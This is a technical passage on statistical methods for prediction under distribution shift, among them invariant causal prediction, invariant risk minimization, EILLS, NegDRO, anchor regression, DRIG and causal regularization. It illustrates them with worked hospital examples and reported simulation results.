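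The noise terms $u_j$ are independent of each other. An *intervention* replaces the equations of one or more variables and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a hospital that buys a new blood analyser changes the equation for the blood reading but not the one for how an infection develops.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) builds on a consequence of this definition. If no environment intervenes on the outcome, the outcome's equation is the same in all of them. Because the noise in that equation is independent of the outcome's direct causes, the distribution of the outcome given all those causes is also the same in every environment, however much the inputs change.

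Other sets of inputs have no such guarantee. Suppose age affects kidney function, which affects length of stay. A drug that protects the kidneys of older patients changes the relation between age and length of stay, even though kidney function affects the stay as before. An input caused by the outcome is unreliable too, because an intervention may replace the equation that determines that input and so change its relation to the outcome. The argument also fails if a hidden variable influences both the outcome and one of its direct causes, since the noise is then not independent of that cause.

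### One cause and one consequence

Let $Y$ be the severity of a patient's infection, $X$ the dose of bacteria that caused it, and $Z$ a blood marker that rises with severity. All three are measured from their means, and $X$ has variance 1:

$$Y = X + \varepsilon, \qquad Z = Y + \eta, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = 1, \quad \mathrm{Var}(\eta) = v$$

The variance $v$ depends on the laboratory. It is 0.5 at the first hospital and 2 at the second, and the two have equally many records. The best linear predictor at either hospital, or for their merged records, has the form $(1-c)X + cZ$. Its error is $(1-c)\varepsilon - c\eta$, so its risk is

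$$(1-c)^2 + c^2 v$$

The best $c$ for a known $v$ is $1/(1+v)$, and the pooled fit uses the average $v$ of 1.25. The invariant fit uses only $X$.

| Fit | $c$ | Risk at $v = 0.5$ | Risk at $v = 2$ | Risk at $v = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital's own | 0.667 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Second hospital's own | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Pooled | 0.444 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 4.26 |
| Invariant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

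Only the invariant fit has a risk that does not depend on the laboratory, but its risk is no lower than any other fit's at either training hospital. It has lower risk than the pooled fit only where $v$ exceeds 3.5, which is 1.75 times the largest value in the training data. An analyst who expects new laboratories to resemble the old ones should keep the marker.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, use the camel example to make the same objection. Ignoring the background is best if the usual pairing of animals and backgrounds reverses completely, but it can reduce accuracy wherever more than half of the animals still appear against their usual background.

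The case for the invariant fit therefore depends on how large a set of targets the analyst wants to guard against. Fan and colleagues prove that the causal coefficients minimize the worst-case squared error over all distributions that preserve the mean outcome given its direct causes and that limit the outcome's remaining variance and the size of the inputs. This set is far larger than the set of mixtures that group DRO covers, and it includes hospitals where the marker falls as the infection gets worse.

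### Invariant causal prediction

In practice the analyst rarely knows which inputs are causes. *Invariant causal prediction* (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, finds them by testing every subset of the inputs:

1. Regress the outcome on the inputs in the subset.
2. Test whether one set of coefficients fits every environment, with errors that have the same distribution everywhere.
3. Accept the subset unless the test rejects it at level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
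4. Report the inputs that belong to every accepted subset.

The set of direct causes passes the test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it passes, the intersection can contain only direct causes. The chance of reporting any false cause is therefore at most $\alpha$, without correcting for the number of subsets tested. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables the environments changed.

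Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments that switched off genes in yeast. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in these experiments than in ordinary yeast, so the empty subset failed the test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene passed.

The drawback of this guarantee is that ICP often reports no causes. In the infection example, the subset $\{Z\}$ fails because the slope of severity on the marker alone is 0.8 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second. $\{X, Z\}$ also fails. $\{X\}$ passes, but so does the empty subset, because severity has a variance of 2 at both hospitals. The intersection of the passing subsets is therefore empty, so ICP does not report $X$ as a cause, even with unlimited data. If the bacterial doses also varied more at one hospital than at the other, the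 empty subset would fail and ICP would report $X$.

An empty result is much less useful to someone who needs a prediction than to a scientist who wants to avoid false discoveries.

### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaces the search over subsets with a search over representations of the data. This matters for images, where a single pixel is neither a cause nor a consequence of anything useful. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a simple predictor $w$ turns the features into a prediction. In the definition that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) restates, the combination is invariant if the same $w$ is the best possible one in every environment:

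$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls the whole problem generally infeasible. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1 and penalizes the gain that rescaling the prediction could bring:

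$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big]$$

For squared error, the derivative is $-2\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(X)(Y-\Phi(X))]$, so the penalty is zero when the prediction is uncorrelated with its error in every environment. In the infection example, the only linear formulas that satisfy this are the causal formula and the one that predicts the mean for everyone. The causal formula has the lower risk, so IRMv1 selects it if $\lambda$ is large enough.

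However, this is only one condition per environment, which is too few when there are more inputs. Add a second marker, $W = Y + \text{noise}$. Suppose the first hospital measures $Z$ well and $W$ badly, with noise variances of 0.5 and 2, and the second hospital does the reverse. Then the formula

$$0.385\,X + 0.308\,Z + 0.308\,W$$

has zero penalty at both hospitals and a risk of 0.38, compared with 1 for the causal formula, so IRMv1 prefers it. At a hospital where both noise variances are 20, its risk is 3.9. The original constraint has the same weakness, because the analyst may choose this combination itself as the representation.

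*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) proves a similar result for classification. In its linear model, IRM can fail to find the invariant predictor unless there are more environments than unreliable features. In the nonlinear case, the paper constructs a predictor that satisfies the penalty almost perfectly on the training environments but behaves like one trained on pooled data when tested far from those environments, which is the situation IRM was designed for.

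Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study even simpler problems with two binary features, modelled on the examples that motivated IRM. They show that minimizing IRMv1 can give a predictor that does worse in new environments than pooled training, even with unlimited data. They trace this failure to the gap between the full definition of IRM and IRMv1, the practical version, which allows only a linear $w$. They also find that small sampling errors can change the solution a great deal.

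### Environment invariant least squares

Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), the method of Fan and colleagues, also adds a penalty to the pooled risk, but it checks each selected input separately. With $K$ environments of equal size, the objective is

$$\frac1K\sum_e R_e(\beta) \;+\; \gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq 0}\;\frac1K\sum_e\Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - X^\top\beta)\,X_j\big]\Big)^2$$

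If a formula's errors are uncorrelated with every input it uses, least squares on those inputs gives the same formula. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the coefficients are the best ones for the chosen inputs in every environment. A formula with no inputs also has zero penalty, and the pooled risk is included to rule it out.

In the example with two markers, the misleading formula's errors have a covariance with $Z$ of 0.23 at the first hospital and −0.23 at the second. The EILLS penalty detects this, but the IRMv1 penalty does not. In the original example with one marker, the causal formula minimizes the EILLS objective once $\gamma$ exceeds about 4.7.

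The method requires a condition on the environments. Call an input *spurious* if it is not a direct cause but is correlated, on average over the environments, with the outcome's noise $\varepsilon$. Write $\beta^{(e,S)}$ for the best coefficients in environment $e$ when the formula may use only the inputs in $S$. The condition is then

$$S \text{ contains a spurious input} \;\Longrightarrow\; \beta^{(e,S)} \neq \beta^{(e',S)} \text{ for some } e, e'$$

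The condition requires every set of inputs that includes a spurious one to have different best coefficients in at least two environments. Under this condition, a large enough $\gamma$ makes the causal coefficients the unique minimizer. Fan and colleagues show that no method that uses only linear information can succeed under a weaker condition.

With $p$ inputs and $n$ records per environment, and in well-behaved cases where a moderate $\gamma$ is enough, the estimation error is at most of order

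$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nK}} + \frac{p}{n}$$

The first term is the usual error of a regression on all $nK$ records. It dominates as long as there are fewer than about $n/p$ environments. With 10 inputs and 1,000 records per environment, that limit is about 100 environments. EILLS can therefore benefit from the combined sample size much as pooling does, but the pooled fit has a bias that does not shrink with more records. Inputs that are only slightly spurious are hard to detect, but Fan and colleagues prove that the same error bound holds even when the method fails to remove them.

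The more similar the environments are, the larger $\gamma$ has to be. If 90% of animals match their usual background in one collection and 60% in the other, a moderate value is enough. With 90% and 89%, $\gamma$ must be much larger, and the method needs more data.

### Why invariant sets are hard to find

Both ICP and EILLS have to consider every subset of the inputs, and 25 inputs have more than 33 million subsets. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that each method took over half an hour with 25 inputs.

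Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of inputs has the same nonzero best coefficients in two environments, even when the analyst knows all the variances and covariances exactly. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof rewrites any instance of 3SAT, a standard logic problem, as an instance of this one. The problem is still NP-hard when the environments satisfy the EILLS condition and so determine the answer uniquely.

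Choosing a small set of useful predictors is also hard in the worst case, but the lasso, a fast method, still predicts well under mild conditions. Gu and colleagues show that invariance has no comparable fast method. For some problems, every fast algorithm's error shrinks arbitrarily slowly as the data grow. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach a related conclusion by assuming that a certain sparse-recovery problem has no fast solution. They construct cases, with as few as two environments, where exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a moderate number of records but no fast algorithm can.

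These results concern the worst case, so extra assumptions or approximations may still help. Fan and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice of inputs with a smooth approximation so that they can use ordinary gradient methods. This worked in their simulations with 70 inputs, but it is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Gu and colleagues instead penalize each input according to how much it makes predictions vary between environments. The resulting estimators lie between the pooled and the causal fit.

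### Negative weights

Wang, Hu and colleagues avoid the search over subsets by assuming more about how environments differ. Their method, negative weight distributionally robust optimization (NegDRO), modifies group DRO. The weights $w_e$ still sum to one, but each may now be as low as $-\gamma$:

$$\min_\beta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_e w_e R_e(\beta), \qquad \sum_e w_e = 1,\quad w_e \ge -\gamma$$

For a given formula, the worst choice of weights puts $-\gamma$ on every environment except the one with the highest risk, which gets the rest. Substituting these weights gives

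$$\max_e R_e(\beta) + \gamma\sum_{f}\Big(\max_e R_e(\beta) - R_f(\beta)\Big)$$

An environment with a lower risk than the worst one adds to the objective, by an amount that grows with $\gamma$. In the limit of large $\gamma$, the method chooses the formula with the lowest risk among those with equal risk in every environment. In the infection example with one marker, the solution is $c = 1/(3 + 1.5\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0$ this is 0.33, which matches both the group DRO solution and the fit to the second hospital alone. It falls to 0.22 at $\gamma = 1$ and to 0.06 at $\gamma = 10$.

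Equal risk alone does not make a formula causal. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore assume *additive interventions*, in which each environment adds its own random disturbance $\delta_e$ to the inputs' equations and leaves everything else unchanged. The risk of a formula $\beta$ is then a part that is the same in all environments plus

$$d^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_e\delta_e^\top]\,d$$

where $d$ is a linear transformation of $\beta - \beta^*$, the gap between the formula and the causal coefficients, and is zero only if the gap is zero. Now suppose that the disturbances in one group of environments are, on a weighted average, larger in every direction than those in another group. Any formula with a nonzero $d$ then has a higher average risk in the first group. Only the causal formula can have the same risk everywhere.

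Under this condition, gradient descent works even though the objective is not convex, because any point where it stops is close to the causal coefficients when $\gamma$ is large. This is consistent with the hardness proof, which allows environments to differ in arbitrary ways.

This assumption is strong, though. In the two-marker example, each hospital measures a different marker badly, so neither has larger disturbances in every direction. The misleading formula has a risk of 0.38 at both hospitals, so NegDRO accepts it, as IRM does. EILLS identifies the causal formula from the same two hospitals, but its search is much slower.

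### Bayesian and quantile versions

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, model the spurious inputs explicitly. Their method, BEIR, assumes that each input either influences the outcome with a single coefficient shared by all environments or responds to the outcome with a separate coefficient in each environment. The method computes the probability of each role given the data, so a relation that changes between environments is evidence that the input responds to the outcome. An extended version, BEIR+, then removes inputs unrelated to the outcome.

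Their simulations had 50 records per environment and 14 inputs, of which two were causes, eight were spurious and four were irrelevant. The table shows how often each method selected exactly the two causes. BIP is an earlier Bayesian method.

| Environments | BEIR+ | BIP | EILLS | Pooled Bayesian selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 17% | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 95% | 40% | 7% | 0% |

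The comparison somewhat favours BEIR+ because the simulated data came from a linear model with normal noise that closely resembles the one BEIR fits, and the other methods ran with their default settings. EILLS also had little data. In simulations without irrelevant inputs, all the invariant methods improved substantially when Zhang and colleagues increased the records per environment from 50 to 200, while the pooled methods hardly improved.

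*Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) adapts EILLS to quantiles, such as the median or the 80th percentile of the outcome. Extreme values affect quantiles less than they affect means. In a simulation with 12 inputs and normal noise, the quantile method and EILLS were about equally accurate. When the noise in one of the two environments had such heavy tails that its variance was infinite, EILLS did not converge to the true coefficients as the sample grew. It also missed more causes and kept more spurious inputs. The quantile method, fitted at the median, stayed close to the true coefficients.

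Quantiles can also reveal causes that do not affect the average. In another simulation, one input changed only the spread of the outcome. The median version often missed this input and EILLS rarely selected it, but the version for the 80th percentile nearly always found it. Such an input might matter to a hospital planning its number of beds, since unusually long stays concern it more than typical ones. As with EILLS, finding the exact solution requires searching all subsets of inputs, so Fu and Jiang use an approximation when there are many inputs.

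### How many environments, and how different?

We cannot tell from one environment's data, such as data from a single hospital, whether a formula that gives the exact mean outcome is the causal one. Fan and colleagues show that for any wrong formula that uses a non-causal input, there is a distribution, consistent with the same causal coefficients, in which that formula gives the exact mean outcome.

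These methods need more than one environment, but how many varies. According to both Fan and colleagues and Wang, Hu and colleagues, the existing guarantee for linear IRM requires at least as many environments as inputs, and few datasets have that many. EILLS and NegDRO can work with two environments, regardless of the number of inputs, if the two differ in the right way.

Two different environments can still be uninformative by coincidence. In an example from Fan and colleagues, $X$ and the noise in the outcome $Y$ each have variance 0.5, and a consequence of $Y$ is $Z = sY + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $Z$ alone is $s/(s^2+1)$, which is 0.4 at both $s = 2$ and $s = 0.5$, so $Z$ looks as invariant as $X$ across those two environments. Predictions from $X$ and from $Z$ also have the same average risk, 0.5, so EILLS cannot choose between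 them. ICP also compares the errors, and it would reject $Z$ because the errors of predictions from $Z$ have variance 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other.

Zhou, Li and colleagues measure diversity by how far the average values of the spurious features move between environments. They study a linear model in which these movements cover every spurious direction. The number of records needed per environment is then proportional to

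$$\frac{k(d-k)}{K\,\Delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of invariant directions, $K$ the number of environments and $\Delta$ the size of the movement. Doubling the number of environments halves the records needed in each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the movement cuts the total to a quarter. If the environments do not move the spurious features at all, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant directions.

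The simulations by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. With a single true cause, two identical environments rarely led to the right answer, however many records they had. Adding a third environment in which all the spurious relations had the opposite sign helped a great deal. Three environments with 25 records each, including the reversed one, gave better results than two identical ones with 50 each. A hospital network that can choose which data to add should therefore prefer an unusual hospital to a large one, provided that only its inputs are unusual and the outcome arises in the same way as elsewhere.

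### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

All these methods assume that no environment changes the outcome's own equation, but they differ in what they assume about its noise and about hidden common causes. ICP requires the noise to have the same distribution in every environment. NegDRO requires only the same noise variance, and it allows hidden common causes if the interventions are additive. EILLS does not allow hidden common causes, but it allows the noise variance to change as long as the mean outcome given the direct causes stays the same.

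None of these methods can handle a change in the causal slope itself. Suppose that in the example with one marker, the effect of the bacterial dose on severity is 1 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second. With enough data, ICP rejects every subset, so the analyst at least knows there is a problem. Once $\gamma$ exceeds 9, EILLS drops even the true cause and predicts the mean for everyone. Its average risk is then 1.63, compared with 1.06 for a formula that uses only the dose, with the average slope of 0.75. Methods that shrink or average slopes handle such changes much better because they do not require any slope to be exactly the same across hospitals.

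Researchers sometimes know which environments to leave out. In an analysis of protein signalling in human immune cells, Zhang and colleagues dropped every experiment that had directly perturbed the protein they were predicting. Fu and Jiang used the same dataset but were less sure which proteins the experiments had affected, so they analysed all 28 pairs of eight experiments separately and kept the relations that many pairs supported. An experiment that changed the outcome's mechanism could distort only the seven pairs that included it.

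Neither precaution helps if the mechanism changes only at the target. Suppose the dose has a slope of 1 at both training hospitals, but a new protocol at the eleventh hospital gives the strongest antibiotics to the patients with the highest doses, so the slope there is −1. The invariant formula then has a risk of 5, compared with 2 for predicting the mean.

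## Protecting against shifts of limited size

An invariant predictor is safe against arbitrarily large changes in the inputs, but, as in the infection example, it is less accurate than it could be when the changes are small. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, and propose a single tuning constant, $\gamma$, that moves the fit gradually from ordinary least squares toward the causal coefficients. The analyst sets $\gamma$ according to how large a shift the predictor should withstand.

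### Anchor regression

The method needs an *anchor*, a variable that influences the system but that nothing in the system influences. Hospital labels often qualify. Measure all variables from their overall means, and write $r = Y - X^\top\beta$ for a formula's error and $P_A r$ for the part of that error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. With hospital labels, $P_A r$ is simply the average error at the patient's hospital. Anchor regression minimizes

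$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big]$$

The first term is the scatter of errors within hospitals, and the second measures how much the hospitals' average errors differ. At $\gamma = 1$ they add up to the pooled risk, so the result is ordinary least squares. At $\gamma = 0$ only the first term remains, which is equivalent to subtracting each hospital's averages from its records before fitting ("partialling out"). As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the fit approaches two-stage least squares, the standard way to estimate a causal effect with an instrument.

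Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, stress how easy the computation is. With hospital labels it has three steps:

1. Centre the inputs and the outcome.
2. For each variable, multiply every hospital's mean by $\sqrt\gamma$ and leave each patient's deviation from that mean unchanged.
3. Run least squares on the transformed records, or the lasso if there are many inputs.

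With $\gamma = 4$, for example, if a hospital's patients are two years older than average, the regression is fitted as if they were four years older than average. Econometricians have long used the same algebra in *K-class estimators*, which reduce the large variance of two-stage least squares.

The robustness guarantee assumes a linear structural model in which the anchor $A$ adds a shift $MA$ to the equations. At a new hospital, another shift $u$ replaces $MA$, while the coefficients and the noise stay the same. A formula's error is then a noise part plus a part proportional to the shift. The first term of the objective is the variance of the noise part, and the second is the mean square of the shift part in the training data. Multiplying the second term by $\gamma$ therefore gives the error under shifts $\sqrt\gamma$ times as strong. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective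 equals

$$\max_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_u[r^2] \quad\text{over all } u \text{ with}\quad uu^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top$$

where $\preceq$ means "no larger in any direction".

Their numerical example fits two equally large hospitals that differ in how much sedative they give. Let $A$ be $+1$ at one and $-1$ at the other, and let $H$ be an unrecorded severity of illness that raises both the dose $X$ and the length of stay $Y$:

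$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

The noise terms and $H$ are independent with variance 1. The table gives the expected squared error at a new hospital where a fixed shift replaces $A$.

| Fit | Slope | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out ($\gamma = 0$) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
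| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variables ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With $\gamma = 5$, anchor regression has the smallest worst-case error over shifts up to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. The causal slope of 1 does better only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

A valid instrument affects the outcome only through the inputs, whereas an anchor may also affect the outcome or the hidden variables directly. When it does, the data no longer determine the causal coefficients, but the guarantee still holds and covers shifts in the level of the outcome itself. In one example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead of the input, and the causal slope predicted worse than least squares, partialling out and anchor regression at every size of shift.

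### Using differences in variance

Anchor regression learns only from differences in means. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, developed a method that also learns from differences in variance, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It treats the least disturbed environment as a reference, such as a set of cells that nobody has manipulated. With $R_0$ for the risk there and weights $\omega_e$ that sum to one, DRIG minimizes

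$$R_0(\beta) + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\big(R_e(\beta) - R_0(\beta)\big)$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is least squares on the reference environment, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the pooled fit. Larger values of $\gamma$ penalize formulas that predict worse where the disturbances are larger.

In a linear structural model, a formula's error is a linear combination of the disturbances in the equations, so its risk depends only on their second-moment matrix $S$. DRIG therefore minimizes the worst-case risk over all targets with

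$$S \preceq S_0 + \gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S_e - S_0)$$

At $\gamma = 1$, the right-hand side is the average of the training matrices, which is the limit of what the pooled fit protects against. Anchor regression adds only $(\gamma-1)\sum_e\omega_e\,\mu_e\mu_e^\top$ to this average, where $\mu_e$ is the mean disturbance in environment $e$, measured from the reference. If the environments add independent disturbances, $S_e - S_0$ is at least as large as $\mu_e\mu_e^\top$ in every direction. For $\gamma \ge 1$, DRIG's protected set therefore contains anchor regression's, which contains the pooled fit's. When the environments differ only in their means, DRIG and anchor regression coincide.

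The difference in size between DRIG's set and anchor regression's depends on the data. In an example by Shen and colleagues with one input, the second environment adds a disturbance with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its mean square is 1.25. The pooled fit protects against disturbances with a mean square of up to 0.625. At $\gamma = 5$, the limit is 1.125 for anchor regression and 3.125 for DRIG. Group DRO, which guards against mixtures of the training environments, has a limit of 1.25 and no constant that could raise it.

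### Causal regularization

DRIG's guarantee assumes a linear structural model and, in its basic form, a reference environment that is the least disturbed. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci and colleagues, November 2026) drops both assumptions. It uses two environments and requires little more than finite second moments of the inputs and the outcome.

The method starts from the difference between the two risks, $R_1(\beta) - R_2(\beta)$. Let $G$ be the difference between the environments' values of $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ and $h$ the difference between their values of $\mathbb{E}[XY]$. The risk difference is flat where

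$$G\beta^* = h$$

This solution is called the *causal Dantzig* estimator. At $\beta^*$, the average product of the error and each input is the same in both environments. If the environments differ only through independent disturbances added to the inputs, and $G$ is invertible, $\beta^*$ equals the causal coefficients, even with hidden common causes.

The risk difference can be positive for some formulas and negative for others, so it cannot serve directly as a penalty. Causal regularization replaces the eigenvalues of $G$ with their absolute values, which gives a matrix $|G|$ and a *convexified* risk difference that is never negative:

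$$D(\beta) = (\beta-\beta^*)^\top|G|\,(\beta-\beta^*)$$

It then minimizes

$$\frac{R_1(\beta)+R_2(\beta)}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,D(\beta)$$

This sum equals the worst-case risk over all joint distributions of inputs and outcome whose second-moment matrix is at most the training average plus $\gamma/2$ times the matrix that defines $D$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the pooled fit here, whereas anchor regression and DRIG give it at $\gamma = 1$.

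In the infection example, the two hospitals differ only in the marker's noise variance $v$, which is 0.5 at one and 2 at the other. With weight $c$ on the marker, $D$ is $1.5c^2$ and the objective is

$$(1-c)^2 + (1.25 + 0.75\gamma)\,c^2$$

This is the risk at a hospital with $v = 1.25 + 0.75\gamma$. At $\gamma = 5$ the method therefore guards against noise variances up to 5 and sets $c = 1/6$.

| Fit | $c$ | Risk at $v = 0.5$ | Risk at $v = 2$ | Risk at $v = 5$ | Risk at $v = 20$ |
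|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.444 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 4.26 |
| Causal regularization, $\gamma = 5$ | 0.167 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Invariant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The intermediate fit has the lowest risk of the three when $v$ is between about 2.3 and 11.

Anchor regression with hospital labels cannot find this compromise. Every variable has mean zero at both hospitals, so every formula has an average error of zero at each. The second term of the anchor regression objective is therefore zero, and the method returns the pooled fit for every $\gamma$. DRIG does find the compromise, at $\gamma = 6$ because of the different scale.

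DRIG and causal regularization give different formulas when neither hospital is less disturbed than the other. With the two markers from the previous section, each hospital measures a different one badly, and the pooled formula has a risk of 0.38 at both. If the hospitals are weighted equally, DRIG penalizes only the gap between their risks, so it gives the pooled formula for every $\gamma \ge 1$. Causal regularization penalizes both markers. At $\gamma = 5$ it gives each marker a weight of 1/7, which raises the risk at the training hospitals to 0.56. If both noise variances rise to 20, this formula has a risk of 1.33, compared with 3.9 for the pooled formula.

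The method can give very poor estimates when the slopes themselves differ between environments. Suppose the bacterial dose is the only input. Its slope is 1 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second, and its variance is 1 at the first and 1.2 at the second. Then $\beta^*$ is $(0.6 - 1)/(1.2 - 1) = -2$. At $\gamma = 5$ the fitted slope is −0.125, which has the wrong sign for both hospitals, while the pooled slope is 0.73. The worst-case theorem still holds, but it now covers targets that few analysts would expect. If the dose had the same variance at both hospitals, $\beta^*$ would not exist.

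### Tests on cells and in a light tunnel

The main real-data test uses human retinal cells in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time. The task is to predict the activity of one gene from nine others. Each suppressed gene defines an environment, and unmanipulated control cells provide the reference. Shen and colleagues trained on 11,485 control cells and ten environments, then tested on the 50 unseen environments where a fit to the control cells did worst. DRIG's worst-case error fell as $\gamma$ rose and levelled off beyond about 5. Anchor regression generally had a higher worst-case error than DRIG, and group DRO did worse than both.

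*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of training environments in the same setting. The table shows the average worst-case squared error over 20 random draws of about 5,000 cells.

| Environments besides the controls | Pooled fit | Anchor regression | DRIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 |
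| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 |

These figures make the robust methods look better than they are, because Yang and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by looking at the test errors and the test environments are the hardest 50 among hundreds.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* instead reports results for all 417 unseen environments, with $\gamma$ chosen from the training data alone. Its two training environments were the control cells and 1,120 cells from four suppressed genes. Pooled least squares had the lower error in about 75% of the unseen environments, usually by a small margin, while causal regularization had larger gains in a few, as one would expect of insurance. When each training environment had only 100 cells, pooled least squares had the lower error in only 22.8% of the unseen environments. This result is harder to interpret because the chosen $\gamma$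 was only 0.28, compared with 1.93 for the full data.

The second experiment by Berarducci and colleagues tests whether the method finds causes, not how well it predicts. It uses a light tunnel, a laboratory device of known causal structure with lamps, polarizers and sensors. The outcome is the infrared reading at one sensor, and five of the 17 inputs are its direct causes. The researchers fitted all 1,378 pairs of 53 environments, and cross-validation chose a positive $\gamma$ in 857 of them. In those 857 pairs, the share of non-causes left out (specificity) rose from 0.641 with pooled least squares to 0.681 with the method, while the share of true causes found fell from 0.647 to 0.637. On average, the method kept 3.8 of the 12 non-causes, compared with 4.3 for least squares. The gain may be small because none of the inputs is an effect of the sensor reading, so least squares had no misleading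 marker to rely on.

Shen and colleagues also tried DRIG on intensive-care data. They predicted patients' heart rates two to three days after admission, training on 784 patients from four US regions and testing on 67 patients in Boston. DRIG had a lower error than the pooled fit, while anchor regression and group DRO did not improve on it. This is weak evidence because there were only 67 test patients. The data also did not satisfy the assumption that one region is the least disturbed.

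### How large should $\gamma$ be?

The right value of $\gamma$ depends on future shifts, which the training data may not reveal. Shen and colleagues say that without data from the target, the analyst has to choose $\gamma$ from knowledge of the field. This is sometimes feasible. If a regulator bans blood analysers with a noise variance above 4, causal regularization needs a $\gamma$ of about 3.7 in the infection example.

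Causal regularization chooses $\gamma$ by cross-validation, picking the value with the smallest convexified risk difference on held-out training records. With unlimited data, this difference keeps shrinking as $\gamma$ grows, so only sampling error stops the procedure from choosing the largest value available. In two of the paper's simulations, it chose the largest value, 30. The selected $\gamma$ therefore reflects how precisely the data determine $\beta^*$ and is a poor guide to how far the next hospital will differ from the old ones.

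If the new hospital comes from the same population as the old ones, an analyst can also choose $\gamma$ by the share of hospitals to protect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, anchor regression minimizes a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor. The part of a formula's error that comes from the shift is then normal, and its square stays below $\gamma$ times the mean square with a probability given by a normal table. The probability is 68% at $\gamma = 1$, 95% at $\gamma = 3.84$ and 97.5% at $\gamma = 5$. An analyst who wants the lowest possible bound on the risk at 95% of hospitals would therefore choose 3.84. With only ten hospitals, however, the normal approximation is hard to check.

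### Shifts in directions never seen in training

Raising $\gamma$ extends protection only in directions where the training environments already differ. Suppose both training hospitals have the same distribution of bacterial doses, with variance 1, and severity rises by 1 for each unit of dose. The dose may cause the whole increase, or an unrecorded immune weakness may raise both dose and severity while the dose has no effect. Both explanations fit the training data equally well.

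Now every patient at a new hospital receives a dose 3 units higher. A slope of 1 adds nothing to the squared error under the first explanation and 9 under the second, while a slope of 0.5 adds 2.5 under both. Anchor regression, DRIG and causal regularization all keep the slope of 1, because their penalties do not involve the dose when its distribution is the same at both training hospitals.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, turn this kind of hedging into a general criterion. They consider linear models with additive shifts in the inputs and possible hidden common causes. The training data determine the causal coefficients only along the directions of the observed shifts, so a whole set $\Theta$ of models fits the data. For each model $\theta$ in that set, let $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ be the targets that it allows,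 given a stated limit on future shifts. The *worst-case robust risk* of a formula is

$$\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}_\theta} R_P(\beta)$$

Its smallest value over all formulas is the best protection any method can guarantee from these data. Kostin and colleagues prove that earlier methods fall short of this optimum when the target shifts in unseen directions. In their experiments, the shortfall grew with the proportion of unseen directions, and the ranking of the methods changed. Their criterion still requires the analyst to assume a limit on the size of unobserved shifts.

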